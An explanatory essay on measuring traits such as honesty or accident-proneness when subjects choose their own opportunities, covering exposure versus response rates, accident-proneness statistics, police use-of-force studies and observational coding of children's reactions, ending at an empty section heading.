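# Measuring a disposition when the subject chooses its own opportunities

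## Why a count of outcomes is not a measure of disposition

A disposition, such as honesty, caution or proneness to accidents, is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation. Nobody observes a disposition directly, so employers, insurers and researchers work from a record of what the subject did. A count of lies, broken rules or crashes is the easiest thing to take from that record, but it also depends on how often the subject was in a position to lie, break a rule or crash, and people have considerable control over that.

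Suppose that in one year Ana files 100 expense claims and pads 5 of them, while Ben, at the same firm, files 20 and pads 4. Ana padded more claims, but Ben padded a larger share of his, 20% against her 5%. Even the rate doesn't show that Ben is less honest if Ana asked for the travelling post, where taxis and cash meals leave few receipts and padding is easy. Her claims then differ from his, and given the same claims he might pad half of them, or no more than he does now. Her reason for asking also matters. The request is strong evidence of dishonesty if she made it because padding would be easy, but no evidence about her honesty if she made it because she likes trains. A rate of padding per claim omits this evidence.

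An *opportunity* is an occasion on which the behaviour could have occurred, which in this example is a claim that someone could have padded. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity a subject met, measured in occasions, hours, kilometres or actions. The *response rate* is the share of opportunities on which the behaviour occurred. A *chosen opportunity* is one that the subject sought, accepted or created, like Ana's travel claims. An *assigned opportunity* is one that the subject received from the investigator or by chance, as when an auditor gives both employees the same bundle of receipts to write up.

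A simple identity relates the count to the disposition. Sort the situations a subject can meet into kinds, fine enough that opportunities of one kind are alike in whatever affects the response. If the subject meets m₁ opportunities of kind 1 and responds to each with probability p₁, meets m₂ of kind 2 with probability p₂, and so on, then the expected count is

E(N) = m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + … + mₖpₖ

The p's represent the disposition and the m's represent exposure. Venezian's *The Distribution of Automobile Accidents* uses the version with a single kind of situation, in which a driver's expected number of accidents is the number of opportunities for an accident per unit of time, times the probability of an accident at each opportunity, times the length of the period.

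The count can mislead when one person has more opportunities than another, as Ana did. Dividing by the number of opportunities corrects for that, but not for differences in the kinds of opportunity. For example, two clerks, Cara and Dan, might both pad 10% of the claims they file without a receipt and 1% of those they file with one. If Cara files 90 claims without receipts and 10 with, while Dan files 10 without and 90 with, Cara's expected count of padded claims is 9.1 and Dan's is 1.9. Yet both file 100 claims and would be equally likely to pad any given claim.

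The problem is worse when the m's depend on the p's, because the trait behind the response also leads the subject to seek or avoid occasions for it. Someone who enjoys padding expense claims may seek the travelling post. Someone who knows he can't resist claiming an undocumented taxi fare may turn the post down, which leaves him with a spotless record despite a high response rate in the situations he avoids. The same trait can therefore raise or lower exposure, and without knowing which, we can't even tell whether the count overstates or understates the disposition.

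### The share of relevant cases

Philosophers met a related difficulty when they tried to define words such as "fragile". On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it underwent the stimulus. An irascible man, for example, is one who would become angry if someone provoked him. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) states this analysis and calls it false, crediting the refutation to C. B. Martin. One problem is interference, as when a fragile glass survives a fall because something masks its fragility.

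Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, argue that the analysis still fails when the stimulus is made very exact, down to the height of the fall and the hardness of the floor. They imagine a sturdy concrete block that breaks only if it lands on one particular corner, at exactly the right angle and force. The block satisfies one exact conditional, but nobody would call it fragile. They propose instead that a thing has the disposition to M when C if and only if it "would M in some suitable proportion of C-cases". Unlike an all-or-nothing conditional, this also makes sense of comparisons, since one glass can break in more of the cases than another.

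Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, accepts the central idea but sees a problem with treating a "case" as a type of event, such as a drop from one metre onto stone. Such a case would count towards fragility only if the object would break every time. If an object had a 1% chance of surviving any drop, no case would count towards its fragility, though it is plainly fragile. Vetter instead treats each case as a single complete possible occasion, with its outcome settled, and asks in what share of those occasions the object breaks.

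On that reading, a disposition looks much like a response rate, except that the share is taken over all the relevant cases, including those that never arise. A glass that has stood on a shelf for a century has a breakage count of zero but is still fragile. Ana's 5% is a share of the claims she filed, and it measures her disposition only to the extent that those claims represent the relevant cases. The formula does not specify which cases are relevant or how large a proportion is "suitable". Context settles both in ordinary speech, but in a study the researchers have to decide them and write them down.

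### Accident proneness

Statisticians encountered this problem when studying factory accidents. Haight (2001) recounts in *Accident Proneness* that the British government set up the Industrial Fatigue Research Board during the First World War out of concern over deaths and injuries in war production. Records of small accidents among women in munitions works showed that a few workers had several each while most had none, so it was natural to ask whether those few were accident-prone.

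Greenwood and Yule (1920), in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, began with the distribution that chance alone would produce. If the period is divided into many short moments, and every worker runs the same small risk in each, whatever has happened to her before, then the proportion of workers with n accidents follows the Poisson distribution, e^(−λ) λ^n / n!, where λ is the average number per worker. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so a variance well above the mean suggests that equal chances alone do not explain the accidents. Their figures for women making six-inch shells over five weeks are as follows.

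| Accidents | Women observed | Expected from equal chances (Poisson) | Expected from unequal liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

(The original heading gives 648 women, but the observed column adds up to 647.) The mean is about 0.47 accidents and the variance about 0.69. More women had no accidents than equal chances would give, and 26 had three or more, compared with an expected 8 or so.

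Greenwood and Yule considered two alternatives to chance. An accident might change the victim's later risk, or workers might differ in their liability to accidents from the start. They found a general solution for the first hypothesis, but it was too laborious to be of much use. A restricted version, in which only the first accident changes the risk, fitted the records of a shrapnel shop poorly. The hypothesis of unequal liabilities gave a formula that was easy to fit from the mean and variance, and it did reasonably well in 14 sets of data. They acknowledged that they had chosen the curve for the liabilities for convenience. The comparison was therefore not quite fair, because only the hypothesis of unequal liabilities was easy to compute.

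Newbold (1927), in *Practical Applications of the Statistics of Repeated Events, Particularly to Industrial Accidents*, studied 8,962 workers in 39 groups, who had 16,188 accidents, mostly cuts, bruises and burns. With one small exception, the groups departed from pure chance in the same way as the munitions workers. The formula for unequal liabilities always fit better than the Poisson, though it still fit some groups poorly. Bates and Neyman (1952), in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, report that by the middle of the century researchers customarily assumed that each person has a personal accident rate that changes little over the years. Because of this assumption, employers in some hazardous occupations were trying to exclude applicants with bad records.

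### Three mechanisms, one distribution

The formula that fitted well is the negative binomial distribution. Unequal liability, unequal exposure, and accidents that make further accidents more likely can each produce it exactly.

Start with unequal liability. Each worker has a fixed expected number of accidents λ, and λ varies across the workforce along a gamma curve, a skewed curve over the positive numbers whose shape depends on two constants, r and c. A worker with a given λ has no accident with probability e^(−λ). Averaging this over the gamma curve gives the proportion of the whole workforce with no accident,

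P(0) = (c/(c+1))^r

and the same averaging for n accidents gives

P(n) = (c/(c+1))^r × r(r+1)…(r+n−1) / (n! (c+1)^n)

This is the negative binomial distribution. Its mean is r/c and its variance is r/c + r/c², which is always more than the mean. For the shell workers, r is about 0.96 and c is about 2.06. The standard deviation of the liabilities divided by their mean is 1/√r, so under this model the standard deviation of the women's liabilities was about equal to their mean. Newbold found a spread of the same order in the factories she studied.

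Now suppose every worker has the same probability p of an accident at each opportunity, and only their exposure m differs. A worker's expected number of accidents is λ = mp. If m follows a gamma curve, so does λ, because multiplying by a constant only changes the scale. The curve of λ, and therefore every P(n), is the same as before. The averaging works the same way whether λ varies because of the person or her workload. Venezian makes this point about motorists, who could be identical in skill and differ only in how far they choose to drive. If both p and m vary, the excess of the variance over the mean measures the spread of their product, but it does not determine how much each contributes.

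Contagion, in the statisticians' sense of accidents that breed accidents, needs no differences between workers at all. Let time t run from 0 to 1 over the period, and suppose that a worker who has had n accidents by time t runs a risk at that moment of

(r + n)/(c + t)

per unit of time. Each accident raises the risk, perhaps by shaking her nerve, and the passage of time lowers it as she gains experience. The probability that she gets through the whole period unhurt is the exponential of minus the total risk, which for n = 0 comes to (c/(c+1))^r, the same P(0) again. To have exactly one accident, at time t, three things must happen:

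- she reaches t unhurt, with probability (c/(c+t))^r;
- she has the accident then, at the rate r/(c+t);
- she has no other before the end, with probability ((c+t)/(c+1))^(r+1).

Multiplying these cancels every term in t and leaves (c/(c+1))^r × r/(c+1), which is the negative binomial P(1). The later terms follow in the same way. With the constants for the shell workers, a first accident would roughly double a woman's risk of another at that moment. That alone would account for the last column of the table, even if no woman had started out clumsier or busier than the rest.

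This scheme descends from George Pólya's work in 1930, and Bates and Neyman took up the comparison in the second part of their study, *True or False Contagion*. One model assumed that people differ and there is no contagion, and the other that people are identical and there is contagion. In *Some memorable incidents in probabilistic/statistical studies*, Neyman (1979) recalled that they expected such opposed assumptions to produce very different distributions, and hoped to use accident records to decide between the models. But both models produce the same distribution. Neyman discussed this as a case of non-identifiability, where different mechanisms imply the same observable distribution, so no amount of such data can identify the true one.

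The dates of the accidents cannot distinguish differing liabilities from this contagion scheme. If liabilities differ, a worker who has had n accidents by time t is probably one of the more liable, and the best estimate of her personal rate is (r+n)/(c+t). Under the contagion scheme, that is exactly her actual rate. The two mechanisms therefore lead to the same forecast for every worker at every moment, and to the same histories. Dates can help detect some other versions of contagion. For instance, if accidents raised the risk and experience never lowered it, the whole group's accident rate would rise over the period.

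So a stable record is weaker evidence of proneness than it looks. Newbold correlated the same people's accidents in two periods and found positive coefficients of about 0.2 to 0.6 in nine of eleven groups. Stable liability would produce that, but so would a permanently more dangerous bench, or contagion. Her better evidence came from four groups in one factory, where some workers had injuries from home treated in the works ambulance room. Their accidents at home and at work correlated at about 0.2 to 0.3, which a dangerous bench at work would not explain. This favours a personal cause, but that could still include a readiness to go to the ambulance room, or a habit of doing more with one's hands in both places, which is a difference in exposure. Newbold wrote that no statistical adjustment could separate the personal part of λ from a constant difference in outside risk, and that one had to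 choose the working conditions carefully and then study the particular people.

The absence of excess spread does not show that people are alike either, because chance variation obscures the differences between them when the expected numbers are small. Newbold cites 134 miners in a single pit, of whom 103 made no sickness claim in a year, 27 made one and 4 made two, exactly as a Poisson distribution predicts. She was confident that the same men would have been found to differ if they had been watched for longer.

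The ambiguity matters in practice because each explanation calls for a different policy. If workers differ in liability, barring those with bad records from a dangerous job prevents accidents. If they differ only in exposure, the same policy removes those who did the most work and passes it to others who run the same risk each time they do it. If having one accident makes another more likely, it makes sense to help a worker after her first. Kemp and Kemp (2005), in *Accident Proneness*, review five competing models and conclude that attempts to identify the right one, so as to change behaviour and reduce accidents, have been largely ineffective. They report that research since 1985 has turned to evaluating risk instead. Part of the reason is that, as Venezian observes, accident records usually give the length of the period but not the number of opportunities or the chance of an accident at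 each, so an analyst can estimate only the product of the two.

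## Deciding whether seeking opportunities is part of the trait

Even when records separate exposure from response, an investigator has to decide whether to measure the product of the two or the response alone. They must choose this *target quantity*, the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate, before making any adjustments, because an adjustment that corrects an estimate of one quantity can distort an estimate of another.

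Words such as "honesty" and "caution" can refer to either of two quantities. A subject's *total tendency* is how much of the behaviour it produces when it is free to choose its situations. Its *conditional tendency* is how it responds to a given opportunity, however the opportunity arose. In the identity E(N) = m₁p₁ + … + mₖpₖ, total tendency is the sum computed with the m's the subject chose. Conditional tendency is the set of p's, which one can summarise by computing the sum with the same m's for every subject.

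To forecast its losses, a firm whose clerks pick their own posts needs to measure their total tendency. If it instead sends clerks wherever there is work, it needs their conditional tendency, because their preferences no longer affect which opportunities they meet. A motor insurer that charges by the year needs total tendency, because it bears the cost of however far its customers choose to drive. One that charges by the kilometre is closer to needing conditional tendency, though its customers still choose their roads.

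The rate of misconduct per opportunity offered and the rate per opportunity accepted can rank the same people in opposite orders. Suppose the man who turns down travelling posts because he can't resist claiming an undocumented taxi fare accepts 5% of the posts he is offered and pads his claims in 90% of those. A colleague accepts 30% and pads her claims in 20% of those. He pads in 4.5% of the posts offered and she does in 6%. A firm that lets people choose their posts therefore loses money less often with him, but a firm that assigns posts should send her, because she pads less often once she has the post.

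Total tendency also depends on the available opportunities. If the firm stops reimbursing fares without receipts, everyone's total falls, though nobody has become more honest. A full definition of the target quantity therefore specifies the subjects, the period, the options open to them, and who does the choosing.

### When adjusting for opportunity helps

Adjusting for opportunity means comparing subjects who had the same opportunities, or reweighting their records as if they had. Whether this helps depends on why the subjects had those opportunities.

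Sometimes outside circumstances determine which opportunities a subject meets. Cara and Dan padded each kind of claim at the same rates, but Cara filed more claims without receipts. If the firm had posted her to a rural district where taxi drivers issue no receipts, her higher count of padded claims would reflect the posting. Recalculating both records with 50 claims with receipts and 50 without removes this false difference, giving each clerk 5.5 padded claims. The district may also affect how clerks respond to the opportunities they meet, for example if its manager approves every claim without reading it. The district is then a *confounder*, something that influences both the opportunities and the behaviour, and the investigator has to compare clerks within the same district.

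Ackermans (2022), in *Causal bias in measures of inequality of opportunity*, describes a confounder in college admissions. A committee judges applications on quality without knowing any applicant's religious group. Upbringing influences both which group applicants belong to and how much they value academic work. One group can then win more places even though belonging to it has no effect on anyone's chances.

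Adjusting for opportunity has a different effect when the trait leads people to seek opportunities. Suppose people could cheat unobserved in a certain task, and dishonest people enter it 80% of the time and honest people 30% of the time.

| | Enter the task | Cheat once in | Enter and cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest people | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Honest people | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Ratio | 2.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |

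Entry is a *mediator* here, a step through which the disposition produces the outcome. Comparing only the people who entered gives a ratio of 3.5. That ratio is correct for conditional tendency but far too low for total tendency, because it leaves out that dishonest people are 2.7 times as likely to enter.

How much of the 50-point gap between 56% and 6% comes from seeking depends on how the gap is split. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) sets out a standard method. Applied to these numbers, it multiplies the extra 50 points of entry by the dishonest cheating rate of 70%, which attributes 35 points to seeking. The remaining 15 points are the extra 50 points of cheating multiplied by the honest entry rate of 30%. If the extra entry is instead multiplied by the honest cheating rate, seeking accounts for only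 10 points and cheating for 40. Both calculations are correct, so a claim that seeking explains 70% of the gap, or 20%, means little unless the investigator says which one produced it. Ratios avoid this difficulty, because the entry ratio of 2.7 and the cheating ratio of 3.5 multiply to about 9.3 in either order.

Entry may also depend on both the trait and something else. For example, suppose dishonesty and need are unrelated in a population of 400, with 100 people in each of the four combinations, and everyone who is dishonest or needy enters the task. Of the 300 entrants, the 100 who are not needy are all dishonest, while only half of the 200 needy entrants are. The needy therefore look more honest than the others among entrants, though not in the whole population. Entry is a *collider*, a variable with two or more causes, and selecting cases by it makes those causes appear related.

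Ackermans gives a case in which workers in two occupations earn wages that depend only on their hours. An accident then kills everyone in one occupation who was at the workplace late in the day, mostly people who worked long hours. Among the survivors, occupation now correlates with pay, though no survivor's prospects have changed.

A collider can distort even the comparison of conditional tendencies. Suppose that in the population of 400, dishonesty adds 40 percentage points to a person's chance of cheating and need adds 30. Honest people then cheat 10% of the time if comfortable and 40% if needy, and dishonest people 50% and 80%. The honest entrants are all needy, so they cheat 40% of the time, while the dishonest entrants are half needy and half comfortable, so they cheat 65% of the time. The gap among entrants is therefore 25 points instead of 40. An investigator who had recorded need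 could recover the 40-point effect by comparing honest and dishonest entrants who are needy. The same comparison is impossible for comfortable people, because none of the honest ones entered.

In that example entry is a mediator as well as a collider, since dishonesty works partly through it. Police stops have the same structure.

### The dispute over police stops

Police officers decide whom to stop, and most records of what they do begin with the stop. If the trait being measured is a tendency to treat people differently by race, a stop is an opportunity the officer chose, and the use of force is the response.

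In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force*, Fryer (2016) analysed about five million stops that New York police recorded between 2003 and 2013. In the raw data, officers used some force on 15.3% of white civilians and were 53% more likely to use it on Black civilians. Controls for the civilian's behaviour, the setting, the precinct and the year reduced this to an odds ratio of 1.178. To study shootings, Fryer compared cases in Houston in which officers fired with a sample of arrests there in which lethal force might have been lawful. Officers were 27.4% less likely to shoot at Black civilians than at white ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

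Fryer states that these results are conditional on an interaction with the police. He also tried to measure bias in the stops themselves, but the answer depended on the comparison group. Black New Yorkers were over-represented among stops by a factor of 4.23 relative to their share of men aged 18 to 34. The factor was 1.43 relative to their share of arrests for ten kinds of felony and misdemeanour, 1.03 for six felonies, and 0.546 for robberies alone. The last figure would mean that police stopped too few Black New Yorkers. Fryer left the problem unsolved, and his main findings were unchanged when the study appeared in a journal in 2019.

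Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that adding control variables often cannot fix a comparison of how often recorded stops of Black and white people end in force. Their unit of analysis is any occasion when an officer sees a civilian, whether or not a stop follows. Some situations, such as a violent crime in progress, lead to a stop whatever the person's race. In others, such as a movement that looks furtive, an officer may stop a Black person but let a white person pass. If so, recorded stops of white people include only the serious situations, while recorded stops of Black people include both kinds. Serious situations are more likely to end in force, so the comparison makes officers look less biased than they are, or even biased against white people.

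In round numbers, the uncorrected comparison attributes 10 of every 100 uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians to race, which implies that the other 90 would also have happened to white people. But if about a third of the stops would never have happened to white people, no force could have followed in those cases, and only about 60 of the 90 would still have happened. Race then accounts for roughly 40 of the 100. In their full calculation, Knox and colleagues put the share at 39%, compared with 10% uncorrected. Over the eleven years, officers laid hands on Black or Hispanic civilians about 307,000 times when they would not have done so had the civilians been white, compared with an uncorrected estimate of 75,000.

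Almost all of the correction comes from that assumed third. Police records alone can't supply that figure, because they are compatible with nearly any share of discriminatory stops. Knox and colleagues calculated 32% for Black civilians from an earlier study that compared stops with previous arrests. They also used a study in which stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime 3.8% of the time for white people and 2.5% for Black people. If the extra stops of Black people never turned up evidence, they would have to make up about 34% of all stops of Black people to produce that gap. The share would be higher if some of them did, so 34% is a minimum. The agreement between the two estimates is encouraging, though both studies used records from the same police force.

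Knox and colleagues have since corrected some details. The *Erratum* (2020) lowers the minimum estimate of how often officers pushed Hispanic civilians against a wall because of their ethnicity from 26 to 22 extra cases per 1,000 encounters. Fryer's approach implied 2.4. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) report in *Corrigendum* that a coding error in one table applied a share of 35% to Black civilians instead of the stated 32%. They say that the numbers change only slightly and that their conclusions still hold. Their reanalysis covers non-lethal force in New York, so it doesn't show what a corrected estimate for the Houston shootings would be.

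Zhao and colleagues went after total tendency directly. They wanted the ratio of the risk of force for Black civilians to the risk for white civilians across all encounters, including those in which the officer let the person pass. It can be found from

ratio over all encounters = ratio among people stopped × (odds that a stopped person is Black ÷ odds that an encountered person is Black)

If 80% of the people stopped belong to a minority that makes up 25% of those encountered, the multiplier is (0.8/0.2) ÷ (0.25/0.75), or 12. In the New York data, the ratio among people stopped was 1.29. Zhao and colleagues got 13.6 when they used a population survey of the metropolitan area in place of the missing record of encounters, and 32.3 when they used a national survey of people's contacts with the police.

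The uncertainty in these figures is much greater than the width of their confidence intervals (12.8 to 14.3 for the first). The multiplier of ten or more depends on who counts as available to be stopped, and changing that choice moved Fryer's estimate from 4.23 to 0.546. Zhao and colleagues call their outside data crude approximations. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of using population figures this way at all, because police often stop people who live elsewhere.

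Zhao and colleagues also show that officers can be biased against a minority in both stopping people and using force, even though the average effect of race among the people stopped has the opposite sign. This can happen if most of the people officers encounter are white, and officers stop some white people they would have ignored if those people had been Black. The records then contain many of those stops, but few stops of Black people whom officers would have ignored if they had been white.

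*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) defends the conditional measure for cases with two deciders. Its example is a prosecutor who reads the files of people whom police have arrested and decides whether to charge them. The arrests may well be discriminatory, but they happen before the prosecutor learns anyone's race, so the prosecutor's own bias can't have caused them. If researchers have everything the prosecutor saw, they can compare files that are alike except for race and estimate how the prosecutor responds to a given file. The method fails if the prosecutor also relied on information the researchers don't have, such as witness statements, and that information was more common in the files of one race.

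They concede that police use of force is a harder case, because the same officer usually decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and it is difficult to vary the officer's perception of race between the two decisions. Knox and colleagues attribute the problem to the officer's suspicion or sense of threat, which can prompt both the stop and the force, and which the officer's own report captures poorly. It has the same role as need did among the 400 people, except that nobody has recorded it reliably.

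Gaebler and colleagues add that whether a measure of bias counts as a total depends on the stage at which measurement starts. The combined bias in arresting and charging is a total for people whom police have stopped, but for the larger group whom police have seen, it is conditional on the stop. They rank neither quantity above the other. More recently, *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) proposes further target quantities and argues for using mobility data.

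So part of the dispute is about which question to ask. One question is how much more force Black New Yorkers meet because of their race, and answering it requires data on whom the police saw as well as whom they stopped. Another is whether officers are quicker to use force on Black people once they have stopped them, which requires a trustworthy record of what made each officer suspicious. Fryer's controls partly address the second question, but his odds ratio of 1.178 is not a safe estimate for either one.

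### Choosing situations as part of personality

Few people would call an officer unbiased for treating everyone alike after a stop if the officer stopped only Black people. Personality psychologists who study *situation selection*, or how people seek out some settings and avoid others, extend this reasoning to traits in general. A sociable person talks more at a party and also goes to more parties. A study that put everyone at the same party would measure how much each person talks but not how often they choose to go to parties.

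The philosophers' account of dispositions allows seeking opportunities to count as part of the trait, because it does not specify which cases are relevant. A glass has no influence over the shelf it stands on, so an investigator can pick the cases without losing any information about its fragility. People arrange many of their own cases, partly because of what they are like. If the trait excluded this arranging, two people who padded the same share of their undocumented claims would count as equally dishonest, even if only one of them went looking for such claims.

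Houdek (2017), in *A Perspective on Research on Dishonesty*, gathers evidence that people sort themselves into situations that suit their dispositions. Gregarious workers tend to hold more social jobs, and people who fear heights seldom build skyscrapers. Houdek expects similar sorting between workplaces where dishonesty is easy and those where it is not, with honest employees leaving a firm that requires them to deceive. He suggests that accounting for this sorting could show that moral character matters more to dishonesty than experiments with random assignment indicate. The few experiments in which people choose whether anyone will check their results fit that view. But Houdek is arguing for new research, and he accepts that other influences may matter more than sorting.

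Avoidance is harder to interpret. Houdek mentions people who cut up their credit cards or keep no alcohol in the house. Their total tendency to overspend or drink may be low because their conditional tendency is high and they know it. One could call such a person self-controlled, since he has found a way to behave as he wants, or weak-willed, since he would give in if he had the opportunity. Both descriptions can be true, and a single score for "self-control" would hide the difference.

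The case against counting opportunity-seeking as part of the trait is strongest when the subject had little choice. Someone in debt may take a cash-handling job because it was the only one on offer, and taking it is then evidence of need. Houdek cites research in which single parents were less willing than people without children to work in occupations with many accidents. A low accident count among them might reflect their responsibilities at home more than any skill at avoiding accidents. Duty can also limit choice. An officer patrols the precinct that a superior chose, and a worker does no overtime if the contract forbids it. And a person who did not know that a task allowed cheating can't have entered it in order to cheat.

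Ackermans discusses the same problem in research on inequality. Economists in that field divide the causes of people's outcomes into "effort", meaning whatever people are responsible for, and "circumstances", meaning everything else. When circumstances influence effort, the researcher has to decide whether people are responsible for the part of their effort that their circumstances caused. Ackermans argues that measuring inequality of opportunity commits the researcher to a normative position on such questions. So does measuring honesty in order to assign blame. An insurer that only wants to forecast next year's claims can ignore the question, as long as the constraints on its customers don't change.

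An intermediate target quantity includes only the difference in seeking that remains among people with similar means, duties and knowledge. In the earlier example, people entered the corruptible task 80% and 30% of the time. Suppose those figures are 60% and 40% among people with equal debts and information. If they still cheat 70% and 20% of the time once in, they both enter and cheat 42% and 8% of the time. The ratio is 5.25, between the conditional ratio of 3.5 and the total ratio of 9.3.

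Matching on debt works only if the debts are independent of the trait. If some dishonest people are in debt because earlier employers dismissed them for cheating, matching on debt removes part of dishonesty's effect, just as comparing only entrants would. The investigator therefore has to find out how the debts arose before deciding whether to adjust for them.

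## Recording opportunities and responses separately

Measuring either total or conditional tendency requires a record that separates exposure from response. Records of police stops don't do this, but an investigator who can watch the subjects directly can log each opportunity as it arises, and then what the subject did.

### Defining and logging an opportunity

The definition of an opportunity must not refer to the response. If a playground observer writes down "provocation" only when a child gets angry, every child will appear to get angry at every provocation. A better definition describes what someone else did, such as "another child teases him or orders him about", so it includes times when the child shrugs as well as times when he hits. Ana and Ben's employer could define an opportunity as "a claim for a fare without a receipt", but not as "a suspicious claim", because padding is part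 of what makes a claim suspicious. With video, an investigator can have one person classify each event from a clip that stops just before the child reacts, and another person classify the reaction.

Observers easily miss opportunities that pass without incident. Suppose other children provoke a boy 30 times in a week and he hits back 12 times, a rate of 40%. An observer who notices all 12 fights but only half of the 18 provocations he ignored will record 12 fights in 21 provocations, a rate of 57%.

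Fixing the moments of observation in advance reduces this error. The Child Development Project's *Play teacher contact aggression* (2023), a manual for observing children, divides observation time into 10-second blocks. A tape recorder announces the end of each block, and the observer then enters a code for the child's play, even if it was uneventful. For every observation, the observer also notes the location and whether the teacher was directing the children's activities. If the children were free to pick their own, the observer circles "unsupervised", even if a teacher was present. This roughly distinguishes activities the children chose from those the teacher assigned.

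Two observers should code some of the same material independently, and the investigator should check their agreement on opportunities as well as on responses. The percentage of agreement can be misleading when opportunities are rare. Suppose each observer marks a provocation in 10 of 100 blocks, but only 5 of those blocks are the same. They also agree that 85 blocks contained no provocation, so they agree on 90% of the blocks. But if each had marked 10 blocks at random, they would still have agreed on 82% on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

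κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A high kappa doesn't show that the observers caught every opportunity, because both may have missed the same ones.

### Events and reactions at a summer programme

Psychologists applied this approach to field observations of 336 children from three summers at a programme for at-risk youth. They distinguished five kinds of event: a peer talking to the child, a peer teasing him or bossing him about, an adult giving him an instruction, an adult praising him, and an adult warning or disciplining him. They studied prosocial, aggressive and withdrawn reactions.

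The *event rate* is how often a child encountered a given kind of event, and the *reaction rate* is how often he responded in a given way when he did. These correspond to the m's and p's in the identity for the expected count. For a robot, the reaction rate could be the number of rule violations per event that triggers the rule. The psychologists then compared both rates between an earlier and a later period.

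To see why this matters, suppose that in June other children provoke a boy 30 times a week and he hits back 40% of the time, which makes 12 aggressive acts. In August they provoke him 15 times and he hits back 60% of the time, which makes 9. He commits 3 fewer aggressive acts a week, although he has become more likely to respond to a provocation by hitting. If m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of provocations in the two months, and p₁ and p₂ the response rates, the change splits into two parts:

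m₂p₂ − m₁p₁ = (m₂ − m₁) × (p₁ + p₂)/2 + (p₂ − p₁) × (m₁ + m₂)/2

The first part, the contribution of exposure, is the change in exposure times the average response rate, or −15 × 0.5 = −7.5. The second, the contribution of the response, is the change in response rate times the average exposure, or 0.2 × 22.5 = +4.5. Together they give the fall of 3. With several kinds of event, the investigator applies the formula to each kind and adds the results.

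Using the averages is a convention, because this split is ambiguous in the same way as the gap between honest and dishonest people. The split would be −6 and +3 with June's response rate and August's exposure, or −9 and +6 with August's response rate and June's exposure, and the averages give the midpoint.

A second child can have the same totals for the opposite reasons:

| | June | August | Due to exposure | Due to response | Total change |
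|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First child | 30 provocations, 40% = 12 acts | 15 provocations, 60% = 9 acts | −7.5 | +4.5 | −3 |
| Second child | 20 provocations, 60% = 12 acts | 30 provocations, 30% = 9 acts | +4.5 | −7.5 | −3 |

The first child now reacts worse to provocation but is provoked less often by other children, while the second is provoked more often but has learned to ignore most of it. Both children's totals show a slight improvement. The psychologists found this pattern at the summer programme, where children with opposite changes in their surroundings and reactions showed similar amounts of overall change, so judging the programme by overall behaviour would have hidden the difference between them.

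### When the categories are too coarse

Even the first child's worse reaction could be an artefact of counting all provocations alike. Suppose that all summer he hits back at 20% of teases and 80% of shoves. In June he meets 20 teases and 10 shoves, and hits back 4 + 8 = 12 times. In August he meets 5 teases and 10 shoves, and hits back 1 + 8 = 9 times. The totals are the same as before, 12 out of 30 and 9 out of 15, but he reacts to teases and shoves just as he did in June. His overall rate rises only because shoves make up a larger share of the provocations. If we apply the formula to teases and shoves separately, the whole fall of 3 is due to exposure and none of it to his response.

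At the summer programme, girls' reactions to another child talking to them became more aggressive, while boys' became less aggressive. Reactions to an adult's instructions changed in the opposite way for each group. These differences are uncertain because the programme had few girls, but a single rate of aggression per event would have hidden them.

Finer categories also make the rates less reliable, because each category contains fewer events. The August rate of 20% for teases comes from one blow in five teases, and a second blow would have doubled it. An investigator therefore has to stop dividing well before each opportunity has its own category. It is safest to choose the categories before looking at the responses, since otherwise one can keep redrawing them until a child appears to have improved.

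### Opportunities that the subject provokes

The formula divides a change arithmetically, but it doesn't identify the cause. If a boy hits back less and his classmates lose interest in teasing him, his better response has reduced his exposure. The formula still counts the drop in provocations under exposure, as if it had nothing to do with how he responded.

This complicates the most striking figures from the summer programme. The psychologists tested which changes in event rates and reaction rates best predicted the change in a child's overall aggression. Changes in how often adults warned or disciplined the child accounted for 23% of the variation, and changes in how aggressively the child reacted to adults' instructions added 9%. Changes in aggressive reactions to warnings and discipline added 5%, and changes in how often peers teased or bossed the child added 2%.

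The 23% is good evidence that discipline and aggression change together, but weak evidence that changes in discipline cause changes in aggression. Adults often discipline a child because he has just hit someone, so a rise in aggression could have caused the rise in discipline. The method also added predictors one at a time, starting with the strongest, which credits the first predictor with any variation in aggression that the others could also explain. The result therefore doesn't establish that the children's surroundings mattered more than their reactions.

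Bad behaviour can also reduce exposure to the situations that provoke it. In one experiment, researchers asked 12 adults to teach four pairs of children. In each pair, one child had problem behaviour and the other typically had none. The children with problem behaviour had tantrums, attacked others or injured themselves only when the adults tried to teach them. The adults spent more of their teaching on the other children. When they did teach a child with problem behaviour, they kept to a narrower range of tasks, mostly ones that set off less of the behaviour. A count of tantrums in these lessons would understate these children's tendency to react badly to teaching, because the adults had learned to avoid provoking them.

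An observer can partly deal with this by recording what happened just before each opportunity and who started it. If a boy insults his classmates and they shove him, that shove should be recorded separately from an unprovoked one. His responses to unprovoked shoves then better reflect his conditional tendency, while the shoves he provoked count towards his total tendency. But children who have been quarrelling all week may disagree about who started it, and an observer who missed the beginning can't tell.

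### What parents and teachers can see

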